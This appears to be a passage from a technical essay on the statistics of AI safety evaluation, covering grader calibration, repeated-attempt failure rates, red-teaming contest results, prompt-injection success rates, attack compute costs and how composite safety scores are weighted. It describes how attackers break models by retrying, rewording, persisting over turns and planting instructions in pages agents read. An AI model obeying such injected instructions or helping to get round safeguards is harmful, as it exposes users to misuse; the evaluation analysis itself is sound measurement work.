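Grader errors can distort comparisons even when every model faces the same grader, if the models differ in style or one model's mistakes are harder to spot, as in Fiedler's biology example. Some testers argue that using the same grader makes these errors matter little in comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues make this point about AILuminate, which bases most of its grades on a comparison with reference models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer from documents they look up, gives the argument some support. Pairs of safety graders agreed only moderately, with kappas (another measure of agreement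 beyond chance) of 0.47 and 0.48, but the overall trends were broadly the same whichever grader the researchers used. However, each grader was more sensitive to some subcategories of harm than to others, and this kind of error can distort category results without changing the averages much.

Good results on a public benchmark may not carry over to new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail classifiers, which are models that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. Several, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma, also serve as graders. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on prompts from public datasets, at about 91%, but fell to about 34% on 145 new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from about 56% to 50%, so it was more accurate than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

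The classifiers may have seen the public prompts in training, but we can't establish that from this study because the new prompts were also harder. Young wrote them to disguise harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Almost all of the new prompts were harmful, which favours classifiers that flag many prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also blocked about a third of the harmless ones. With so few prompts, the exact size of the drop from 91% to 34% is uncertain, but it is much too large to be chance.

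### How opposite errors cancel

Many graders can give a probability of failure instead of a yes or no. Such a grader is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual failure rates. For example, 5% of the responses to which it gives a 5% chance of failure should be failures.

A grader can be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated in every category. Suppose it predicts a 5% chance of failure for every response. The true failure rate is 1% in a category containing nine tenths of the responses and 41% in a dangerous category containing the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the grader is perfectly calibrated on average. But its prediction is five times too high in the first category and about eight times too low in the second. In 10,000 responses, it would predict 50 failures in the dangerous category, where 410 would occur.

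Checking calibration separately for each category can still miss opposite errors that cancel out within it. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports an example from predicting whether Qwen3-8B had answered questions correctly. For one set of computer-security answers, the average predicted chance of being correct was 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct where the model's written reasoning presented several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average prediction was about 76% in both groups, even though the researchers had already calibrated the predictions by topic.

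Calibration can also differ between languages. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, are well calibrated only in English. That study and the one on computer-security answers measured confidence in factual answers, so they show that the problem is real but not how large it is for safety graders.

### Multicalibration

Disaggregated calibration means checking the probabilities within each category. Multicalibration goes further and requires them to be right in many categories at once, including overlapping ones. For every category g and every predicted probability p,

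P(failure | prediction is p, response is in g) = p

A single response could count in the categories "fraud", "Hindi" and "written as a story" at once. Calibration within a category requires more than a correct average prediction. If a grader predicts 2% for half the fraud responses and 8% for the other half, but the true rate is 5% in both halves, its average is right even though every prediction is wrong.

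*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that corrects a grader's probabilities without retraining the grader. The procedure rounds the predictions to a fixed set of values and treats each combination of category and predicted value as a cell. For each cell, it takes the difference between the prediction and the failure rate in human-labelled data, squares it, and multiplies the square by the cell's share of all responses. It then corrects the prediction in the cell with the largest result and repeats.

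For the grader that always predicts 5%, the results are 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.0014 for the large category and 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0130 for the small one. The procedure first changes the small category's predictions to 41%, then the large category's to 1%. When categories overlap, correcting one can create errors in another, so the procedure continues until the remaining errors are within a chosen tolerance. Apart from small rounding effects, each correction reduces the overall squared error, so the procedure eventually stops.

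The calibration guarantee is weakest for small categories, where tail failures matter most. It limits the average squared error in each category to the tolerance α divided by the category's share of the data. With α = 0.0001, predictions can be off by about 1.6 percentage points in a category that makes up 40% of the data and by 10 points in one that makes up 1%.

Small categories also need a lot of labelled data. Detommaso and colleagues warn that a cell may contain so few examples that the procedure fits noise. The theoretical guarantee in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) also relies on having enough examples in every cell. With ten predicted values and 100 labels for each, one category needs 1,000 labels. If that category makes up 1% of the test, testers would have to label about 100,000 random responses to get them, so they have to select extra responses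 from that category instead.

Tighter tolerances also require many more labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) reports that the number of labels required by earlier methods grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and with the seventh power for the original method. Halving the permitted error therefore takes 16 times as many labels, or 128 times as many with the original method. These are worst-case guarantees, and real data may need fewer labels.

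The method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fedorova and colleagues applied it to PopQA, a set of factual questions. After ordinary calibration, the average squared error was 0.041 for a typical topic but 0.436 for the worst one, meaning predictions were off by about 66 percentage points. Calibrating by topic reduced the worst figure to 0.090, or about 30 points. Some of the remaining error may be noise, because small topics had few test questions. They also report that adding groups based on the model's reasoning improved predictions of which responses were unsafe.

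### What evaluators should publish

An evaluator should publish a confusion table for each category, with counts as well as percentages. Readers can then calculate sensitivity and specificity themselves and see when a percentage has the wrong denominator. The table should also state who supplied the human labels, because lay annotators can miss dangerous responses. MLCommons commissioned psychiatric experts at Stanford to label responses about suicide and self-harm for this reason.

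In severe categories, people should review every flag. In the example of 100,000 responses, they would read the 1,089 flagged responses, confirm 90 failures and discard 999 false alarms. The measured rate would fall from 1.09% to 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%.

Reviewing flags can't reveal the failures that the grader missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the responses it passed. The 98,911 passed responses in the example contain only ten failures, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. That result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or roughly 300 missed failures. Evaluators can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among responses just below the grader's threshold or those where a harmful topic is presented as education. They then have to record how likely each response was to be chosen and weight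 the results accordingly.

For a small category of severe harm, having experts grade the responses is often simpler than using an AI grader. If a test has 100 bioweapons prompts and one response to each, experts can read all 100 responses. They can't do that if the testers draw 10,000 responses to each prompt, as Angell and colleagues did, because there would be a million to read.

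## Repeated attempts: how one pass rate hides unstable prompts

Few testers can afford 10,000 responses to each prompt, and with only a few they can't measure each prompt's own failure probability, p. It might be 0.01% for one prompt, 5% for another and 100% for a third. A tester who takes one response to each of n prompts and reports the share that failed is estimating the average of these probabilities:

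(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The estimate doesn't show how much the individual probabilities vary. Three responses per prompt make it more precise, but it is still an estimate of the same average.

### From one attempt to many

If an attempt fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts in a row all pass is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

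1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1%, this gives 9.6% after ten attempts and 63.4% after 100.

Two hypothetical models, E and F, both have a 1% failure rate on a set of 10,000 prompts. E has a 1% chance of failing each time it attempts any prompt, while F always fails on the same 100 prompts. After 100 attempts per prompt, E will have failed at least once on about 6,340 prompts, compared with 100 for F.

Ordinary users who ask once face the same average risk with E and F. Any of E's users might get a harmful answer, but a second try will almost certainly give a safe one. F fails only for people who send one of the 100 bad prompts, and trying again doesn't help them.

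An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request needs 100 attempts on average with E. With F, the attacker either succeeds on the first attempt or never does. F looks much safer if the attacker can't reword the request. But if each new wording has a 1% chance of being one that always gets an answer, F also takes about 100 attempts on average, and the attacker can then post the successful wording online for anyone to use. F's failures are easier to find and fix, though.

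Real models fall somewhere between E and F. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the mixture with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). For large k, the share of prompts that have failed at least once is approximately

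1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so new failures appear slowly as k increases. In the table, a third invented model, G, has α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which again gives an average of 1%.

| Attempts per prompt | E: all prompts alike | G: mixed prompts | F: 1% of prompts always fail |
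|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37.3% | 1.0% |

For a given average failure rate, the share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts is highest when all prompts are equally likely to fail. Putting a published failure rate into the k-attempt formula therefore gives an upper limit on that share, and the true share can be far lower.

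Using a separate measured rate for each prompt causes the opposite error. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then predicted what share of the requests would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. They did this for two models, three attack methods and two graders. Predictions from the measured rates were too low by 12 percentage points on average, while those from the Beta distribution were off by 1.7 points. A request with a failure probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of passing all 100 attempts. The tester would then record a failure rate of zero and predict that the request will never fail, although 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure.

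The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other method. More attempts could also reverse the ranking of two models.

### At least one failure or failure every time

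Suppose a prompt's failure probability is 10% and the tester takes ten responses. Whether the prompt fails then depends mostly on the tester's rule.

| Rule for failing the prompt | Chance that the prompt fails |
|---|---:|
| At least one response fails | 65% |
| Six or more responses fail | 0.015% |
| All ten responses fail | 0.00000001% |

Under the first rule, the model passes only if it is safe in all k tries. This is usually the right rule for misuse, because an attacker can ignore nine refusals and use the tenth answer.

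Requiring success every time makes more sense for judging whether a model can do a job reliably than for judging misuse risk, because an attacker can retry. This holds even if a harmful project needs many answers. If an attacker needs ten separate answers and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten on the first try is one in ten billion, but with 50 attempts at each answer it rises to about 95%. The 95% figure assumes that the attacker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, which a novice trying to build a weapon may not be able to do.

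A drawback of the first rule is that any prompt with a failure probability above zero will eventually fail. A result therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester states the number of attempts, and comparisons between models need the same number for each. Grader errors also accumulate, because a single false alarm fails the prompt.

### How unstable real prompts are

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero the model is supposed to always choose the most likely next word. An AI grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

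Between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. For many of these prompts, the label changed only between refusal and partial compliance. If partial compliance counts as a refusal, the average share of prompts with more than one label falls from 24.9% to 11.4% across models.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the most common label among the prompt's 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. Larsen treats this as a measure of how reliable a single response is, but the most common label is a poor standard for judging misuse risk. If a prompt gets three harmful answers in 20, its most common label is still "refusal", yet an attacker who sends it ten times has an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

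The least stable prompts were generally not the most dangerous ones. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. So a large share of unstable prompts doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of severe harm.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of tiny rounding differences in graphics chips' arithmetic. Some of the variation came from the grader, which gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts whose five responses were identical.

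*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) compares a shallow test with a deep one on the same set of about 225 prompts. The prompts come from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark whose categories are based on government regulations and company policies. The shallow test took three responses per prompt at temperature zero, to imitate normal benchmark practice. The deep test took 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B.

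In the shallow test, most models averaged near or above 0.85 on a scale equivalent to AIR-BENCH's, where 1 is safe, 0.5 is a refusal or partial compliance, and 0 is unsafe. About 14.4% of responses failed, counting incoherent answers as well as harmful ones. One model failed about 32% of the time, and the other three failed between 7% and 11% of the time.

These failures were highly concentrated. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three responses failed. All the failures came from the other 18.3%, where about 79% of responses failed (14.4 / 18.3), which is much closer to F than to E. At least two thirds of the pairs with any failure must therefore have failed two or three times out of three.

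The deep test found failures on prompts that had passed the shallow one. This is expected because a prompt with a 5% failure probability has an 86% chance of passing all three attempts but only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100. The estimates for most prompts stabilized after 20 to 50 responses. Broadwater also reports that models with similar AIR-BENCH-equivalent scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability, and that some models changed rank.

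Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk holds for the number of prompts that can fail, but not for the average failure rate. With the same prompts and settings, three responses per prompt give an unbiased, though less precise, estimate of that rate. A twofold difference between models also doesn't have to come from hidden instability. Safe rates of 95% and 90% look similar, although the second model fails twice as often. The two measures also treat partial compliance differently, so they could disagree even about the same responses.

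Repeating prompts helps readers only if testers publish more than the average. For its system card on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported a refusal rate of 92.37%. If every request had the same failure probability, about 55% of them would fail at least once in ten runs. If a few requests always failed and the rest never did, the share would be about 8%. Publishing the number of failures for each request would show which pattern is closer to the truth, without further testing.

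### A contest with 5.7 million attempts

In Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt contest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants tried to make AI models fail. They sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as one attempt. Gray Swan recorded 157,308 breaks, or successful attacks, which is 2.8% of attempts. Per-attempt rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference that the overall rate hides.

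To find the number of attempts that gives an even chance of at least one break, set the k-attempt formula equal to 0.5 and solve for k:

k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

At a success rate of 11.4%, six attempts give at least a 50% chance of one or more successes. At 0.3%, it takes about 231 attempts, or less than four hours at one message a minute. Because the published 0.3% is rounded, the true number of attempts could be from about 198 to 277.

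These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success, but the contest results cast doubt on this. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, achieved a break, although the average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent that many would be virtually certain to achieve a break. Either most participants sent only about ten messages, which would leave 75% of them without a break, or some were much better at achieving breaks than others. Both are probably partly true.

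Attempts also affect one another. In a conversation, the model sees the earlier messages, so one refusal may make the next more likely. An attacker can improve their chance of success by learning from failures and reusing approaches that have worked before. A company may also notice repeated harmful requests and close the account. If it did so after 20 attempts, an attacker with a 0.3% chance per attempt would have only about a 6% chance of succeeding before the account closed, though they could open another.

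The number 231 is therefore a rough guide to scale. A skilled attacker may need far fewer attempts, and an unskilled one may never succeed.

### Results at several attempt counts

Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card gives the chance of a successful attack after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1, 10 and 15 on a newer one.

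Results like these can show how much the test cases differ. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is slightly lower than this after ten attempts but far lower after 100, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.

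VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, so an average of the two settings would misrepresent both.

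Newer models do better, and Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the newer prompt injection benchmark. The company also argues that tests with many attempts deliberately favor the attacker. In some of its tests, attackers can refine their methods on the exact scenarios it uses for scoring. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

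This is a fair argument against treating the result for 100 attempts as the probability of a real breach. It is less convincing when an attacker can place the same hidden instructions on thousands of web pages and wait for different people's agents to read them. Each user would see at most one or two attempts.

Persisting within a conversation is different from making repeated independent attempts. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks that continued over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed at similar rates on single messages, 2.19% and 2.74%, but when the attacker persisted, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. By the k-attempt formula, it would take about five independent attempts against Claude and ten against GPT-5.4 to reach those higher rates. Three Amazon models failed less often in longer conversations, which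 could not happen if each turn only added another independent chance of failure.

### The cost of an attack

One attack method may need far more computation per attempt than another, a difference that counting attempts leaves out. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures attacks in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For each limit on the number of attempts, it records the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation used per request. Plotting that share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve.

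Two measures summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation used per request when the attack first succeeds on at least half of the requests. It is infinite if the attack never reaches half. Average efficiency is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per unit of computation. The first measure is easier to interpret, because the formula given for the second produces an average risk, but the published values are per trillion operations.

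The researchers tested ten models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with up to ten attempts per request. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 under the least and most compute-intensive of their three attack methods. Compute is in trillions of operations.

| Model size (parameters) | Cheapest: success within 10 attempts | Cheapest: compute to 50% risk | Most expensive: success within 10 attempts | Most expensive: compute to 50% risk |
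|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

With the cheapest method, success rates barely differ between the smallest and largest models, but the cost nearly triples. The smallest model fails 99% of the time against both methods, although one costs more than twice as much as the other. A table of success rates alone would not show either difference in cost.

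A model that takes more computation to break isn't always better at resisting attacks. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and uses roughly 15 times as much computation per word. This alone could explain most of the 20-fold increase in computation for the most demanding attack method. Attackers who run the model on their own hardware do need the extra computation, but those who use a commercial service pay whatever the provider charges. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the cost of reliably breaking a model's safeguards in dollars.

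The compute an attack needs also varies between kinds of harm. For a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training, reaching 50% risk with the least compute-intensive method took about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. The safety training raised the overall requirement from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but it made attacks in the cybercrime and illegal activities categories more productive by the efficiency measure. The trained model was also weaker overall against the most compute-intensive method, which succeeded on 67% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 36% for the original model.

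Larger models may behave differently. The researchers also didn't test attacks tailored to a particular model's defences, which would probably lower the costs. Their measures count every successful attack equally, whatever its severity.

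## Averaging over categories: weights, trade-offs and the case for a common factor

Once testers have a failure rate for each category, they usually average the categories into a composite score. The general formula is a weighted average:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is a category's result, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

### Prompt counts as hidden weights

Pooling all the prompts into one failure rate weights each category by its share of the prompts, though the tester may not think of this as choosing weights. In the earlier example of models A and B, hate speech gets 40% of the weight, fraud 30%, self-harm 20%, cyberattack help 9% and bioweapons help 1%. These weights may reflect how easy the prompts were to write more than how much harm a failure would do.

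If every category gets the same weight instead, the ranking reverses.

| What counts equally | Weight of bioweapons | A: failure rate | B: failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each prompt | 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Each category | 20% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

If the other four categories keep the same proportions to each other, A overtakes B once bioweapons has a weight of just over 9%. This is equivalent to counting each bioweapons prompt about ten times, which is the same crossover as in the discussion of severity.

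Equal weights for categories aren't neutral either, because the weight each kind of failure gets depends on how the designer divides the categories. If the designer split hate speech into six categories by target group, and the failure rates stayed the same in each, B would again have the lower average failure rate, at 1.95% against A's 2.1%. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to the indices that governments use to compare countries, warns about this problem. It calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them.

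### How one category compensates for another

Any weighted average lets a gain in one category pay for a loss in another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the rate of exchange. If category j gets worse by one point, the composite stays the same if category r improves by

S = wⱼ / wᵣ

points. With pooled prompts, bioweapons has a weight of 0.01 and hate speech 0.4, so S is 0.025. If B stopped failing on hate speech altogether, its bioweapons failure rate could rise from 11% to 51% and its overall failure rate would still be 1.0%.

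When categories have equal weights, a one-point fall in hate speech failures cancels out a one-point rise in bioweapons failures. One point is a single response in the bioweapons category but 40 responses in the hate speech category, so the composite treats one bioweapons failure as equal to 40 hate speech failures. That ratio is far too low for anyone who considers help with bioweapons thousands of times worse than a hateful message.

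Munda and Nardo's main complaint is that designers choose weights to express importance, but the weights in a weighted average only set how much improvement in one category offsets a decline in another. These trade-offs also depend on how each category is scaled. Suppose a designer rescales each category so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 100, then weights the categories equally. If failure rates range from 0% to 40% for copyright and from 0% to 1% for bioweapons, a rise of one percentage point in bioweapons failures is offset by a drop of 40 points in copyright failures. Adding a model with a 20% bioweapons failure rate would reduce those 40 points to two, although nobody's view of how much bioweapons matter had changed.

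The consistent way to set weights is to ask people which trade-offs they would accept. An evaluator might decide that removing a 0.1% failure rate on bioweapons would be worth a rise from 1% to 3% on hate speech, which makes the bioweapons weight 20 times as large. Five categories require four such judgements. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than rating importance.

For designers who want weights to represent importance, they recommend a rule that compares two models category by category and gives each category's weight to the model that does better on it. This prevents compensation, but it also ignores the size of the gaps. B beats A on hate speech, fraud and self-harm, so with equal weights it wins three to two. Its lead of half a point on self-harm counts as much as A's lead of 11 points on bioweapons. Preventing compensation therefore doesn't necessarily make a tail failure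 more visible.

### The best average in ActBench

*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of both problems. It tests AI agents that work with a user's files, web pages and online services. The benchmark has 300 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and a version containing malicious content for the agent to come across. The attacks cover 15 behaviours, such as leaking data or running unauthorised commands. An agent's score is one minus the average share of an attack's success criteria that it met, so 1 means no sign of a successful attack.

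The published average weights behaviours by their number of test cases. Two behaviours have 42 pairs each, while context flooding, in which an attack overloads the agent's working context, has 11. The table also includes an average that weights all 15 behaviours equally.

| Model | Published average | Behaviours counted equally | Goal hijacking | Deceptive tool invocation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
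| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.716 | 0.720 | 0.358 | 0.430 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.653 | 0.619 | 0.504 | 0.483 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.614 | 0.569 | 0.649 | 0.346 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.598 | 0.585 | 0.283 | 0.460 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.252 | 0.245 | 0.771 | 0.087 |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranks above MiniMax-M3 in the published average but below it when behaviours count equally. One reason is that GPT-5.6 Terra scored only 0.130 on context flooding, the behaviour with the fewest cases.

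Claude Opus 4.8 has the best average either way, yet it scores below 0.5 on two behaviours. On deceptive tool invocation, a form of tool misuse, none of the 22 models reached 0.5 and Opus ranked fourth, so the attacks were hard for every model to resist. On goal hijacking, where malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do, Opus ranked only 11th, while Kimi-K2.6, which was 16th overall, ranked first. The average would badly mislead a company worried mainly about hijacking.

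The scores for single behaviours rest on only 20 pairs on average, with three runs of each attack, so small differences mean little. The level of the scores also depends on another weighting, in which Yao and colleagues counted evidence from system logs for 40% and an AI model's reading of what the agent did for 60%. Opus would average 0.54 on the logs alone and 0.83 on the AI model's reading alone, but in both cases it would have the best average of the models they checked.

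### Why geometric and harmonic means barely help

Yao and colleagues avoided compensation in another part of their work, the search for effective attacks. They wanted attacks that succeeded while the agent still finished the user's task, so they ranked each candidate by the geometric mean of its attack success and task completion scores, which is the square root of their product. An attack that always succeeds but always prevents the agent from finishing the task scores √(1 × 0) = 0, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5.

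The geometric mean is also a common remedy for compensation in composite indices. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, note that the United Nations' Human Development Index uses it. They describe it as one member of a family called power means:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more a low value pulls down the result. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum.

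These remedies do almost nothing for A and B, even with equal weights for the five categories.

| Summary of safe rates | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Geometric mean | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Harmonic mean | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Minimum | 97.0% | 89.0% |

The reason is that safe rates are so close together. For values that don't vary much, a power mean is approximately

Mₚ ≈ m − (1 − p)v / 2m

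where m is the arithmetic mean and v is the variance. B's safe rates have a variance of only 0.0016, so the geometric mean subtracts about 0.08 percentage points and the harmonic mean about 0.17. Even p = −10, a far harsher setting than either, gives B 95.9%.

The OECD handbook argues that geometric averaging gives countries a greater incentive to improve their lowest scores. For B, the extra incentive is small. A one-point gain on bioweapons raises the geometric mean only 11% more than a one-point gain on hate speech, because 99 is 11% larger than 89. The geometric mean falls sharply only when a safe rate approaches zero. If B answered every bioweapons prompt, its geometric mean would be 0 and its arithmetic mean 79.3%. If it answered half of them, its geometric mean would be 86.4% and its arithmetic mean 89.3%.

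The choice of mean matters much more when averaging failure rates instead of safe rates. But the geometric mean then gives extra influence to good results rather than bad ones, because good results are now the low values. B's average falls from 2.9% to 1.4%, and A's falls to zero because A has no failures in two categories. A model could fail every fraud prompt and still get a perfect score if it had no failures in one other category.

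For failure rates, p has to be above 1. With p = 2, which means squaring the rates, averaging them and taking the square root, A gets 1.7% and B gets 5.0%. B's score is then three times A's, compared with 2.4 times under the ordinary mean. But using p = 2 doesn't correct for bad weights. If the categories are weighted by prompt count, B still looks better, at 1.4% against A's 2.2%. The two models' scores become equal only at about p = 3.

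Some statisticians would convert the rates to log-odds, ln[f / (1 − f)], where f is the failure rate. This stretches the scale near zero, so that reducing a rate from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as reducing it from about 9% to 1%. Differences between very safe models become easier to see, but an average of log-odds still lets an improvement in one category offset a decline in another. Halving B's hate speech failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would offset a rise in its bioweapons failure rate from 11% to about 20%. A's zeros are also a problem, because their log-odds are minus infinity. The usual fix is to add half a failure and half a pass to each category, but A's zero out of 900 then scores much better than its zero out of 100 only because that category has more prompts.

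The minimum is the only summary in the table that shows B's problem clearly, but it ignores every category except the worst. Designers can also look for a compromise. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025) describes a European index that uses arithmetic means to combine closely related indicators and geometric means to combine broader areas, so compensation becomes harder as the subjects become less alike. A safety index could do the same, but it would need something stricter than a geometric mean to combine the broader areas. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) proposes reporting an interval of scores that covers different degrees of compensation. With the minimum and the arithmetic mean as endpoints, A's interval would be 97.0% to 98.8% and B's 89.0% to 97.1%. A reader could see from the width of B's interval that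 one category is much worse than the rest.

### The case for a common factor

All these problems matter less if a model that is safe in one category tends to be safe in the others. Suppose each model has an underlying level of safety, θ, and its result in category i is

xᵢ = cᵢ + λᵢθ + eᵢ

where cᵢ reflects how easy the category is, λᵢ is how strongly it depends on θ, and eᵢ is everything else. The weighted average is then a constant, plus (w₁λ₁ + … + wₙλₙ)θ, plus an average of the e terms. If every λ is positive and the e terms are small, any set of weights ranks the models in nearly the same order. There is then little point in arguing about weights.

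Averaging also reduces noise. B's bioweapons failure rate comes from 100 responses and has a standard error of about three percentage points, while its overall rate has a standard error of about 0.1 points. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that an average over a wide range of benchmarks gives useful guidance in practice. In *SHARP*, ranking models by their averages gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their tails, which supports this view.

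Item response theory offers a way to test whether there is a common factor. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and graduate admission tests such as the GRE use it. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. For AI safety, the test-takers are models, the questions are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. In the most widely used version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

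P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 88% for a prompt with a = 2 but only 62% for one with a = 0.5.

A prompt says most about a model when the result is hard to predict. Its information is

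a²P(1 − P)

which is highest at P = 50% and close to zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail. An adaptive test uses this formula to choose the most informative prompt for its current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats. A few well-chosen prompts can then replace hundreds.

The largest such study of AI safety tests is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), whose senior authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 prompts, drawn from eight benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, needless refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness. To see whether short tests work on new models, they estimated the prompts' properties from three quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest.

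On three of the benchmarks, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, estimating full scores from about ten adaptively chosen prompts produced errors 18% to 34% lower than using ten random prompts. The resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94, for 1% to 3% of the cost of a full run. With 50 prompts, however, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

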